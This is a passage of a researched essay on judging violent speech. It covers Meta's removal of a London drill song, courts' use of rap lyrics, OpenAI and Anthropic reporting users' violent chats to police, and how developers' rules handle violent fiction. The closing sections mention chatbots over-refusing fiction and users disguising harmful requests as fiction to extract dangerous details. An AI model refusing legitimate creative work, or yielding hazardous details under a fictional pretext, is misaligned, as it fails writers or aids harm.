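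The moderator may have missed a real danger because they lacked information. But the decision also suggests that the clip doesn't sound like a threat to someone who hasn't heard from the police.

Meta also removed 52 posts containing the song from other accounts and added the clip to a bank of banned material. Software that compares posts with this bank had removed another 112 copies by late August. The software checks only for matches, not whether the original was a threat, so each of these removals repeated the specialists' mistake.

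One of the 52 posts was the rapper's own. The penalty for it pushed his account over Meta's limit for violations, so Meta disabled the account. Six months later an automated process permanently deleted the account, although the Board was already considering the case. The Board had wanted to rule on his post too, but the post no longer existed.

### Two signals from one source

Meta's rule required two signals before its specialists could call a post a veiled threat. The first had to be in the post itself, such as a reference to past violence. The second had to come from the context, such as a report from the target or a local expert's confirmation that the statement was potentially threatening.

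Requiring a second signal is sensible because many harmless songs and news reports mention past shootings. Similarly, a remark about a house's old wiring becomes alarming only when the homeowner explains who sent it. But the second signal is a useful check only if it is independent of the first. Here the police both pointed out the song and confirmed that it was dangerous, so Meta in effect counted one opinion twice.

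The Oversight Board agreed that the verse referred to a real shooting, which satisfied the first part of the rule. It found too little evidence for the second part, because a reference to a five-year-old shooting doesn't show that anyone is in danger now. The Board wanted more specific evidence, such as earlier lyrics that had led to violence or a complaint from the supposed target. Meta had neither, and no user had reported the clip. Meta had received almost 400 reports in an earlier case, about a cartoon that compared ethnic Serbs to rats. But so few people followed the account that posted the clip that the lack of reports is only modest evidence.

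The Board had read the first police request and still thought the evidence inadequate. Nobody else can check that judgment, because the police insisted on keeping the request confidential.

The police also feared that the song would provoke Chinx (OS)'s rivals into attacking someone. As with Waylon Bailey's zombie joke, the expected violence would come from people other than the speaker. The line about the gun might interest detectives investigating the old shooting, but it is weak evidence of whether the rapper planned a new one.

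Meta had a serious argument for removing the song, because police officers know more about London's feuds than a moderator does and wrongly leaving a post online could get someone killed. The Board accepted that such decisions are often urgent and that reasonable people could disagree about this one. In earlier cases, it had not required Meta to wait until violence was imminent. These points might justify taking a song down for a few days while asking the police for details. But the clip was back online for eight days before the second removal, so Meta had time to ask, and the urgency can't explain why the rapper permanently lost his account.

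Meta also cited a report by the think tank Policy Exchange that linked about a quarter of London's gang murders to drill. In an open letter, 49 criminologists, social scientists and professional organizations called the report inaccurate and said it confused correlation with causation. Even if the figure were right, it would not show how many drill songs lead to violence, which is what Meta needed to know.

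Overton's charity compared five musical cultures accused of causing violence, including Chicago drill. It found no evidence that any of them became popular before a measurable rise in gun killings. That is a good reason to doubt sweeping claims about drill, although city-wide homicide figures can't rule out that a particular song provoked an attack.

### 992 requests, all about drill

The Board used Britain's freedom of information law to ask how often the police made such requests. The police first reported 286 requests about music in the year to May 2022. In January 2023 they corrected the number to 992, all of them about drill. Social media and streaming companies removed content after 879 of these requests, or about 89%. Meta received 28 requests and acted on 24, but these figures understate the effect, since one request about "Secrets Not Safe" led to well over 100 removals.

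A high removal rate could mean that the police chose their targets carefully or that companies rarely question them. The figures don't show which, because they don't include an independent judgment of each song. The Board said it could not decide whether the requests were sound police work, but warned that the exclusive focus on one genre raised serious concerns about over-policing. In experiments, people have judged identical lyrics more harshly when told they were rap, so the police should explain why they didn't target other violent music.

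### What Meta changed

The Board's order to restore the clip was binding, but its seven recommendations were not. Meta responded to each in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding A Veiled Threat of Violence*, last updated in June 2023.

| Recommendation | Meta's response |
|---|---|
| Include artistic expression in its statement of values | Agreed |
| Explain publicly that a veiled threat needs two signals | Agreed |
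| Let users appeal specialists' decisions to the Board | Agreed in part |
| Make officials submit a standard form with detailed evidence | Agreed in part, but would not generally demand evidence |
| Publish figures on officials' requests under Meta's own rules | Agreed in part, with no date |
| Preserve accounts involved in the Board's open cases | Would study whether this was feasible |
| Check for bias in decisions that officials prompted | Would recheck a random sample, but called a full study infeasible |

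Meta's refusal to require evidence matters most, because the Board reversed the decision for lack of evidence. A standard form makes requests easier to count, but it doesn't make an officer's vague warning more reliable.

Few eligible people use the new appeal route. According to Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board*, more than 200,000 decisions of all kinds were eligible in August 2024, and people appealed just over 220 of them, or about one in 900.

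The rule itself has become stricter. In 2022 the context only had to confirm that a statement "could be threatening" or could lead to imminent violence or harm. The first option added very little to the signal in the text. As of August 2026, Meta's *Violence and incitement* required one of three context signals:

- Local context or expertise confirms that the statement "could lead to imminent violence".
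- The target, or someone authorized to represent the target, reports it.
- The target is a child.

The third item lowers the standard of proof where a mistake could do the most harm. That choice is defensible, but it isn't evidence that a statement is a threat. The first item still doesn't specify who must provide the expertise or what facts they must give, so a police force could again supply both signals.

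Meta could also remove a drill song under other parts of the policy, without applying the two-signal test. It bans admissions of serious violence, with exceptions for contexts such as redemption and self-defense but none for songs or fiction. A moderator who took Chinx (OS) literally could remove his verse as a confession. Meta also bans threats against police officers "regardless of" whether the threats are credible. As written, this ban covers both N.W.A's protest song and Jamal Knox's song, although credibility was the main difference between them.

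Meta also makes the opposite mistake of missing real threats. In a later case, it found no violation in a post about a human rights defender in Peru, then disabled the account after an outside group it trusts to report risks raised concerns. The Oversight Board unanimously ruled that the post was a veiled threat. In *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, Meta replied that accuracy on veiled threats is hard to measure because each assessment depends on local circumstances. That is true, but without measuring it, Meta can't know which of the two mistakes it makes more often.

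### A poem that says "Kill him!"

Six days before the drill decision, the Board ruled on a post with much more explicit language. In April 2022, a Facebook user in Latvia posted a photograph of what appeared to be a dead body in Bucha, a Ukrainian town where Russian soldiers were accused of killing civilians. According to the Oversight Board's *Russian poem* (2022), the user argued that people had excused Soviet soldiers' crimes in Germany as revenge for Nazi crimes, and that the Russian army had now become fascist itself. The user predicted that after Bucha, Ukrainians "will also want to repeat", then quoted a wartime poem by the Soviet writer Konstantin Simonov that urges readers to kill a fascist, with the words "Kill him! Kill him! Kill!"

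Two moderators in turn judged that the post was hate speech. Meta restored it after the Board took the case, then covered the photograph with a warning screen. A majority of the Board also rejected the screen.

Simonov's lines are instructions to kill when read on their own, but the post quoted them after a passage about how one army's atrocities lead to the next army's revenge. The Board therefore read the quotation as describing what people come to feel in a war, and the post as a warning against a cycle of violence.

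Meta had offered an easier defense, that the poem was about Nazis and that its rules allow people to advocate violence against Nazis. The Board called this unrealistic because the user had just compared Russian soldiers to Nazis. It admitted that some readers might take the post as a call to kill Russian soldiers, but thought the post's "primary meaning" was the warning. The Board's argument is more honest than Meta's, but it depends on judging which of two possible meanings is stronger. The post also says that Ukrainians "will be able to repeat", which some readers could take as approval.

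The speaker's position can also change the result. The Board had earlier upheld the removal of a post in which a regional government ministry in Ethiopia called for killing soldiers who did not surrender. The ministry's page had about 260,000 followers, and people could take the post as an official instruction. The Latvian user, who said they were a journalist, had no such authority.

The post contained everything the moderators needed to understand the poem, so a classifier that read the whole text could have reached the Board's conclusion. Reading all of "Secrets Not Safe" would help less, because a classifier can't tell from a song whether a feud is still active or whether anyone feels threatened.

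### Drill in British courts

British prosecutors also use drill as evidence, and the consequences are much more serious. According to Overton, the BBC reported in 2026 that they had used drill and rap lyrics against 252 defendants in England and Wales between 2020 and 2023. Counsel's *Art not evidence* attributes the number to University of Manchester research, which found 68 cases. An earlier BBC count found nearly 70 trials between 2005 and 2021. Prosecutors may be using rap more often, but the difference may also reflect different search methods. According to AOL's *Rap music used as evidence in scores of trials*, the Manchester researchers relied partly on professional networks, so they probably missed some cases.

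The cases averaged almost four defendants each, partly because English law can convict people of a crime that they intentionally helped or encouraged someone else to commit. In a trial with several defendants, one person's song can help to convict his friends. Prosecutors told a story about gangs in nearly two-thirds of the cases, and 15% of the defendants were 17 or younger, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CPS asked to cease using rap lyrics in case guidance*.

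The Manchester report, *Compound Injustice* (2024), found that prosecutors tend to use rap to suggest a violent mindset, an intention to cause serious harm or gang membership, rather than as a confession. Much of this evidence would probably fail New Jersey's test, which requires a specific link between the lyrics and the crime.

Police Oracle's *Met defend use of drill rap lyrics in criminal trials* (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police defended the practice in August 2026, after campaigners called for a change in the law. The force describes its safeguards in the College of Policing's *Analysing gang-related music linked to serious violence* (2026). A 2021 review found problems with how officers worded and presented their expert evidence. Since February 2026, officers have had to submit all such material to a central team, which rejects some of it. The team's criteria state that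 drill is not inherently autobiographical. They require lyrics to address a disputed issue, such as motive or presence, and to date from around the time of the alleged offense, and they warn that isolated references rarely prove much without corroboration.

These improvements would have kept many of Vonte Skinner's old verses from a jury. But the criteria don't require a detail specific to the crime. They also don't require the officer to interpret the lyrics before hearing what investigators suspect. Interpreting them first would guard against the circular reasoning in the Reaves case in New York. The force says the scheme has made music evidence better and more likely to be admitted, but a judge can admit evidence that an officer has misinterpreted, and the College labels the scheme "untested". The force is still checking its data for racial and age disparities.

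The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, has no separate guidance on music, but its guidance on gangs says that they increasingly use drill to "promote gang culture" and taunt rivals. According to the Law Gazette, the barrister Keir Monteith objected that the guidance neither mentions that drill is a mainstream genre nor warns about stereotypes. The Criminal Bar Association's *CBA response to the CPS Gangs guidance* (2026) called the guidance outdated and sometimes inaccurate.

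The CPS has asked whether to rewrite, move or delete the passage. In its *Consultation on “gang” related offences guidance and musical expression in evidence*, the CPS acknowledges the view that much of the content is fictional or exaggerated, but adds that some lyrics relate to real crimes. The consultation closed in January 2026, and the CPS had not published the outcome by May.

Monteith's campaign group, Art Not Evidence, has drafted a bill and wants courts to presume that creative work is inadmissible. In June 2026 the legal charity JUSTICE began a project with the University of Oxford and United Borders to discourage the use of rap as evidence, according to So (2026), in *Legal thinktank initiates watershed project discouraging rap’s use as criminal evidence*.

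Overton supports the presumption but accepts that a lyric containing a detail only the murderer would know might deserve weight in court. A good law would let prosecutors overcome the presumption with such a detail. The exception also matters to victims' families. Overton's charity found that Black people made up about 40% of London's homicide victims between 2019 and 2023, but 73% of the victims in unsolved cases.

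## Tumbler Ridge and Bonita Springs: violent chats and the decision to call the police

When London police asked Meta to remove a drill song, the company had to decide whether to believe their warning. Chatbot companies, by contrast, see violent messages that the police know nothing about and have to decide whether to report the people who typed them. OpenAI chose not to report a user in Canada who later killed eight people. Anthropic reported a woman in Florida who says she was using its chatbot as a diary, and she now faces a felony charge.

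### An account closed in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had asked about scenarios involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. The Wall Street Journal also reported that employees considered alerting the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

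In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old former pupil, killed eight people and injured about 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account that its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave it to the police.

The reviewers were right that no attack was imminent, since the shooting was about eight months away, so the fault may lie more in the criterion than in how they applied it. Imminence is a sensible test for whether officers need to rush to someone's home tonight, but not for whether anyone should look into a person's situation, because someone who will kill in eight months may not have a plan yet.

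Without the chat history, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers were also right about credibility. The phrase "scenarios involving gun violence" could describe anything from a thriller outline to preparation for murder. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

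### Three reports from Anthropic

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Brinsa (2026) recounts the case in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, drawing on reporting by The San Francisco Standard. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson said the company's safeguards were "working as intended". The man told the Standard he had been joking. As of September 4, police had not arrested him and he faced no charge.

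Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the user said he had Amodei "in his sights", and dates the call a year earlier than Brinsa does. Anthropic told police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them transcripts.

That omission matters because Robert Watts used almost the same phrase about President Johnson, and the U.S. Supreme Court needed the rest of his remark to see that it was not a threat. George T. wrote "I can be the next kid", but a classmate reported in an email that he was "going to be". Officers who receive only a company's summary can't check for missing context or altered wording.

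The Florida messages are better documented. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, September 26, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs told Claude she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right then. Almost 20 hours later she wrote, "This is 100% last chance I'm done", and said she had gotten a new gun that day. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, quotes both messages from an account of the arrest report.

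*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software flagged her statements, and that a human review team read them and reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

Court records list a felony charge, filed on September 30, that carries up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for November 2. When Constantin wrote on October 5, the charge was pending and no court had decided whether her words were a threat.

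Her messages gave a target, a weapon and a time, but the time had passed without an attack before she wrote the second message. That makes the first look more like rage than a plan, although a new gun, if she had one, was a good reason to worry. Deputies, unlike Anthropic, could find out whether she had bought one. This is a strong argument for the company's decision to report her on its own initiative, but it doesn't show that she committed a felony.

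In the third case, a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. The company gave his messages and account data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

In two of these three cases, Anthropic was assessing threats against itself. As with the Texas satire and the Louisiana zombie joke, the people judging the words were also the target, which makes a charitable reading less likely. The employees' fear is understandable. Brinsa notes that within days of the August messages, guards at the company's office stopped a visitor who said someone would kill one of its executives. But when a company is the target, it has a particular duty to give police the whole conversation, so that someone with less at stake can read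 it.

### What the public can see of each decision

Each case involved a flag, a human review, a threshold for calling the police and an action. The companies, the arrest report and news coverage reveal some of these steps.

| | Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI) | San Francisco (Anthropic) | Bonita Springs (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Gun-violence scenarios; the text is not public | A rifle and a named target; no full transcript is public | Two messages quoted from the arrest report |
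| **Flag** | Automated; the score that triggers it is not public | Not described | Automated |
| **Human review** | Yes; employees considered calling the police | The company cites its "safeguards process" without details | Yes; the reviewers' training is not public |
| **Threshold** | "Credible and imminent planning" | No detailed criteria | No detailed criteria |
| **Action** | Ban, no referral | Ban and a call to police four days later | Referral |
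| **Outcome** | Eight people killed | No arrest or charge by September 4 | Felony charge, pending in early October |

Anthropic's general rules on sharing user data with law enforcement do not quite match. Its privacy policy allows sharing when this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", as Constantin reports. A support page quoted by Dellinger describes a narrower exception, for an emergency that could lead to "imminent physical harm or death". A user who threatened to burn down an empty warehouse next year might fall under the privacy policy but not the support page's exception.

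The delay in San Francisco is also hard to assess. If Anthropic believed the man was about to kill its staff, four days was a long time to wait. It may have spent the weekend investigating, or a reviewer may not have seen the messages until Monday. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that don't meet that standard.

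Brinsa was discussing a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published on November 23, 2026. Aaronson and Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about violent content, including on their websites. Research like this can identify what companies have promised, but checking whether reviewers keep those promises would require internal records.

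### OpenAI loosens its criteria

O'Leary wrote to the minister on February 26, 2026, less than four weeks after the shooting. She said that "several months ago" OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts to revise its criteria for referrals. OpenAI no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would report them. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account it had banned in June.

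If OpenAI adopted the new criteria before the shooting, as O'Leary's dates suggest, it could have revisited its earlier decision by applying them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. She doesn't mention any such review. A company that changes its threshold should recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one, which is much less work than searching all its users' conversations again.

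Her assurance about the June account is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Once a company knows who the killer was, it can easily write criteria that would have caught that person. It is harder to know how many harmless users it would report under the same criteria. OpenAI still describes its standard as an "imminent and credible" risk. If reviewers would now refer an account eight months before an attack, "imminent" must mean something much looser than it did in June 2025.

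O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. Those checks matter because human reviewers can only consider what the software sends them.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said they were making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose the number of arrests, the countries involved, or the total for any earlier quarter. A rise in referrals could mean that OpenAI was finding a greater number of dangerous people, or only that it was reporting more people who posed no threat.

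OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's government. Police held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

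If those dates are right, the farmer was first detained around June 20, before the third quarter started, so the referral cannot be one of the 200 or more that OpenAI described. The case may still be a good example of a useful referral, since a child could have been in danger, but it doesn't show how often referrals succeed.

The farmer's lawyer also says that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The program on James Burger's computer similarly recorded his messages but not the other players'. A chatbot's replies can change the meaning of what a user writes. The farmer's messages would be much weaker evidence of a plan if ChatGPT had proposed a crime story and he was supplying the villain's lines, and much stronger evidence if ChatGPT had asked whether he was serious and he said yes.

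OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led police to a weapon, a victim in danger or nothing. OpenAI could also ask outside experts to reread a sample of the conversations it decided not to refer, since referral counts leave out cases like Tumbler Ridge.

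### Can anyone threaten a chatbot?

The Florida prosecution raises a question that the earlier threat cases did not have to answer, because the woman in Bonita Springs typed to a machine. Watts spoke to a crowd, Counterman wrote to a singer, and Burger typed to other players.

According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), Florida's statute makes it a felony to send, post or transmit a written threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting, in a way that lets another person view it, even if the threat never reaches its target. Prosecutors can argue that the woman transmitted her words to Anthropic's computers, where employees could and did read them.

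If courts read the statute that broadly, it could cover almost any violent message to a chatbot whose operator can open the conversation. A court could read it more narrowly and ask whether the writer's method would ordinarily put the words in front of a person. A public post would clearly qualify, but a private chat that people read only after software flags it would be a closer case.

In a hypothetical case, a man furious with his landlord writes "I'm going to shoot him tonight" in a notebook and puts it in a drawer. His cleaner finds it and calls the police. She has good reason to be frightened, but he hasn't threatened anyone, because he wasn't communicating with anyone. If he had written it on a postcard to a friend, he would have told the friend and known that postal workers could read it. A chat with Claude may feel to the user like writing in the notebook, but her message leaves her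 home and passes through other people's hands, as the postcard does.

The First Amendment sets a separate limit, because whether words are a true threat depends on what they convey to the person who receives them. Claude is not a person whom threat law protects from fear. The first human to receive the words was an Anthropic reviewer, and the woman may not have known that the reviewer existed.

A prosecutor could reply that people often make threats through intermediaries. Someone who tells a receptionist that he will shoot the manager has made a threat, even though the receptionist is not the target. But he knows he is speaking to a person who will probably pass the threat on. The comparison works for a chatbot user only if she also expected a person to learn what she had written.

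### A writer who expects no reader

*Counterman* requires at least recklessness for a conviction. A chatbot user is reckless only if she realizes that a person might read her message and take it seriously. If she sincerely believed that only software would process her words, she did not knowingly risk frightening anyone.

Marceno said that users "need to understand that you are never truly anonymous". This is good advice, but it concerns what users ought to know. If the woman should have realized that someone might read her messages but did not, she was negligent, and negligence isn't enough to convict her. Similarly, the wording of Anthropic's privacy policy shows what she could have learned by reading it, not what she knew.

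Other evidence could prove that she knew, such as a warning about an earlier message or a statement from Claude that staff could review the conversation. Her defense would be stronger if Claude had told her that nobody would ever see her words. Both sides therefore need Claude's replies, which the Brazilian farmer's lawyer says investigators did not get in his case.

Her own words are ambiguous. After mentioning the gun, she swore at "you". If she meant the sheriff's office, she may have imagined that deputies would see the message. But people also swear at machines, and she may have been swearing at Claude. "Last chance" could be a warning to someone or refer to her own life, which would be a reason to send help quickly.

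The San Francisco user would have a harder time claiming that he expected no reader. He named Anthropic's chief executive while using Anthropic's product, so he had an obvious reason to think the company might notice. If he was joking at the expense of whoever monitors Claude, he was counting on a reader, though he could still argue that he expected this reader to see the joke. On the question of who received the message, prosecutors would probably have had a better case against him than against the woman in Florida.

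News coverage of these arrests will gradually make it harder for users to say they didn't know about human review. Someone who has read about Bonita Springs and then types a similar message is more likely to be reckless. The same coverage will also discourage users from describing violent thoughts to a chatbot, including those who don't intend to act on them.

A company doesn't need to settle any of this before it calls the police. The Tumbler Ridge scenarios may not have been threats under any statute, because the user may never have expressed an intention to hurt anyone. A company that reports only true threats could therefore miss a killer who describes violence without saying he plans to commit it. It can truthfully tell police that it is worried about a user and doesn't know whether he is serious. It needs much stronger evidence to say that he "was going to kill everyone".

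### The demand for more reports

Families, witnesses and governments have pressed OpenAI to call the police sooner. Witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting announced 30 new lawsuits in September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month the province sued OpenAI in California, arguing that one call to the RCMP, Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

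It is reasonable to say a call "could have" worked, but "would have" is much harder to prove because it depends on what officers would have found in June 2025 and what the law would have let them do about it. They might have discovered that the user had access to guns, or they might have had a short conversation at the door and left. Even if a call would have failed, the ban had an obvious weakness, because it removed one ChatGPT account without alerting anyone who might have intervened.

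A lawsuit by a woman identified as Doe makes a stronger case for reporting in one respect, because she says she told OpenAI about the danger herself. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated a user's account in August 2025, that human reviewers restored it, and that the company warned none of the people named in his chats. In November she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse and copied the San Francisco police and the FBI. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged the notice but did not follow up (Hoodline, 2026). In January 2026 police arrested the user on four felony charges, including assault with a deadly weapon and making a bomb threat.

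These are allegations, and the police already had Doe's notice, so a call from OpenAI might not have changed what they did. But if her account is accurate, OpenAI had a warning from someone who said she was at risk, which Meta lacked in the drill case. Such a warning doesn't depend on the company's own reading of the chats. It should lead to a new review by someone other than the person who restored the account.

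### The cost of a mistaken report

O'Leary mentions hundreds of millions of users. Very few are planning murder, so even an accurate system will flag many people who are not, including some novelists. A novelist writing about a school shooting might ask about the same scenarios as the Tumbler Ridge user. The name of a real person or school is one of the clearest links between a violent story and the real world, so no longer requiring a target makes it harder to tell the two users apart.

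Stricter reporting could also harm people looking for help. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because he is ashamed to tell a doctor. If he expects deputies to come to his home, he may tell nobody. A person planning an attack can switch to an open model on his own computer, where no company reviews the chats, so companies may lose some of the warnings that stricter reporting is meant to collect.

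Companies may not weigh these harms fairly, because they face such different penalties for the two mistakes. A company that fails to report a killer can expect lawsuits from a whole town, while a mistaken report usually harms one user. Law professor Eric Goldman told the Standard that AI companies face "significant liability" if they stay silent and a crime occurs. He added that as the companies become more hated, they face more pressure to over-disclose, even though they know some of the people they report should not be targets.

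Common Dreams goes further and accuses Anthropic of building a "pre-crime" system to watch its critics. Its evidence is a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would try to predict incidents, and an employee's account of using an outside service to help executives avoid a protest. Neither shows that Anthropic searches chats for political opponents. But Anthropic could answer the worry more easily if it published how many users it reports for threats against the company and what police found in those cases.

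Companies can also respond to violent chats without calling the police. O'Leary promised more effort to calm users in distress and direct them to local help. OpenAI also said in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end a conversation when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. These measures don't require anyone to decide what a user intends, and a novelist flagged by mistake would lose an afternoon of work rather than spend a night in jail. But they would not have alerted anyone in Tumbler Ridge to the shooter, so they can't replace police referrals in the most worrying cases.

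The harm from a mistaken referral depends largely on what the police do next. In South Korea they visited a man and found nothing dangerous. In Brazil they held a man for 54 days, and in Florida a woman could go to prison for 15 years. OpenAI and Anthropic can't control the outcome after they call the police, but they can send the full conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and say plainly what they don't know.

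## How AI developers tell their systems to judge intent and fiction

A chatbot has usually answered a violent message, or refused to, before the company considers calling the police about it. A user might type, "Write the scene in my novel where Nora poisons her brother-in-law at his birthday dinner. Make it feel real." Nearly everyone who sends a message like that probably wants a scene for a novel, but someone planning a real poisoning could send the same words.

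Developers can design a system to score how a reader would react to the words, infer what the user is trying to do, or assess what harm the answer could do regardless of the user's purpose. A system can combine these designs, but each leads to different mistakes with Nora's dinner.

### Scoring the reader's reaction

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google sister company, that scores online comments. According to Perspective API's *How it Works*, its models score a phrase by the "perceived impact" it may have in a conversation. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also separately scores threats, insults and profanity.

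The definition of toxicity doesn't mention the writer's state of mind, so this design resembles the objective test. It also assumes that the reader is taking part in an online discussion, which suits comments under a news article but not a novel. If Nora whispers, "You'll be dead before they cut the cake," someone who read that line in a comment thread might well leave the discussion, while a reader of crime fiction would keep reading.

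The big advantage of scoring reactions is that people can check the scores. A company can ask a sample of readers how they took a comment, but it can't look up what the writer intended. Partly for that reason, researchers came to rely heavily on Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, including in tests of language models. Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

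### Inferring the user's purpose

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

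OpenAI presents this mainly as a way to help users get what they want, but the same evidence also helps show whether a request is innocent. A user who has spent three weeks on Nora's childhood and the plot of chapter nine is very probably writing a novel. He may not be writing one if he has instead spent those weeks complaining about his own brother-in-law, whose birthday is on Saturday.

Neither inference is reliable. Many novelists take revenge on their relatives in print, and a patient liar could invent chapter nine. A new user has no history at all. The Spec warns that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what that person really wants, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI was thinking of users who might regret an angry email, but the warning applies at least as well when a model privately decides that someone is a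 poisoner.

### Judging the answer

In 2025 OpenAI described a training method called safe completions. Earlier training had taught models to comply or refuse based largely on how innocent a request looked. The new method rewards a model for giving the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, whatever the user's purpose.

Anthropic gives Claude related advice in its constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave. Claude usually can't verify who is typing, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that works best across all of them.

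If 10,000 people ask for Nora's scene and five of them are planning a poisoning, a scene with a bitter taste in the wine, a slurred toast and a hostess who keeps smiling gives the five nothing they can use and the other 9,995 what they wanted. But if they all ask which poison she used, how much, and how she kept it out of the autopsy report, an accurate answer would help the five poison someone. The chatbot can still write the scene without those details, so it doesn't have to work out which five are lying. The novelists lose little, because hardly any reader will check the dose.

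This reasoning works less well when the danger depends on who will read the text. Anthony Elonis already knew where his wife lived and what stood behind her house. If he had asked a chatbot to turn those facts into a verse about attacking her, the verse would have terrified her without giving him any new information. A system that checks only for dangerous instructions would write it. Developers therefore have to count frightening a real person as a harm, and their systems need context to tell whether the person is real or invented.

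The table shows how each design might handle three versions of the request.

| Request | Reader's reaction | User's purpose | Harm from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dinner scene, after weeks of work on the novel | Passes if the imagined reader knows it is fiction | Writes it | Writes it |
| The same scene with the exact poison and dose | Scores about the same, because a dose is neither rude nor menacing | May include the dose, because the novel looks genuine | Writes the scene without the dose |
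| A scene in which the victim has the name and address of the user's ex-wife, who will receive it | Flags it if the imagined reader is the ex-wife | Refuses if the conversation reveals the plan | Refuses if frightening her counts as a harm |

Users can also disguise a harmful request as fiction. So when a user says they are writing a novel, the chatbot has good reason to depict more violence, but not to provide information it would otherwise withhold.

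Judging only the answer also tells the company nothing about the user, who may get a harmless scene and remain dangerous.

### The written rules on violent fiction

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a red line against using the company's models to "facilitate critical and high severity harms", including acts of violence. Writing a murder scene doesn't ordinarily facilitate a murder, so the red line doesn't rule out crime novels.

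The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has more specific rules, which the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarized in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI banned only sexual content involving minors outright. It restricted hazardous information and sensitive personal data, and it allowed erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. Under those rules, how much blood can appear at Nora's dinner depends on the setting, and a novel is a natural place for it. A working recipe for the poison would be restricted as hazardous information, even in a novel.

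The restriction on hazardous information did not cover transforming text the user supplied. A novelist who pasted in a chapter already containing the recipe could ask for a translation. This makes sense if the concern is how much the model adds to the user's knowledge, since translating the chapter adds little.

Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found that the red lines were unchanged and the document as a whole was "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI therefore probably still separates gore from hazardous information, although a general resemblance can't establish the wording of any one rule. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases, which are common in fiction. For example, a thriller writer may want a poisoning that a toxicologist would find plausible, which takes more accuracy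 than most readers need but less than a poisoner would need.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character. In *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful" while also being honest, thoughtful and caring. The company treats refusing to engage with fiction as excessive caution. When someone wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, it asks Claude to weigh the value of the creative work against the chance that the information could help someone do harm.

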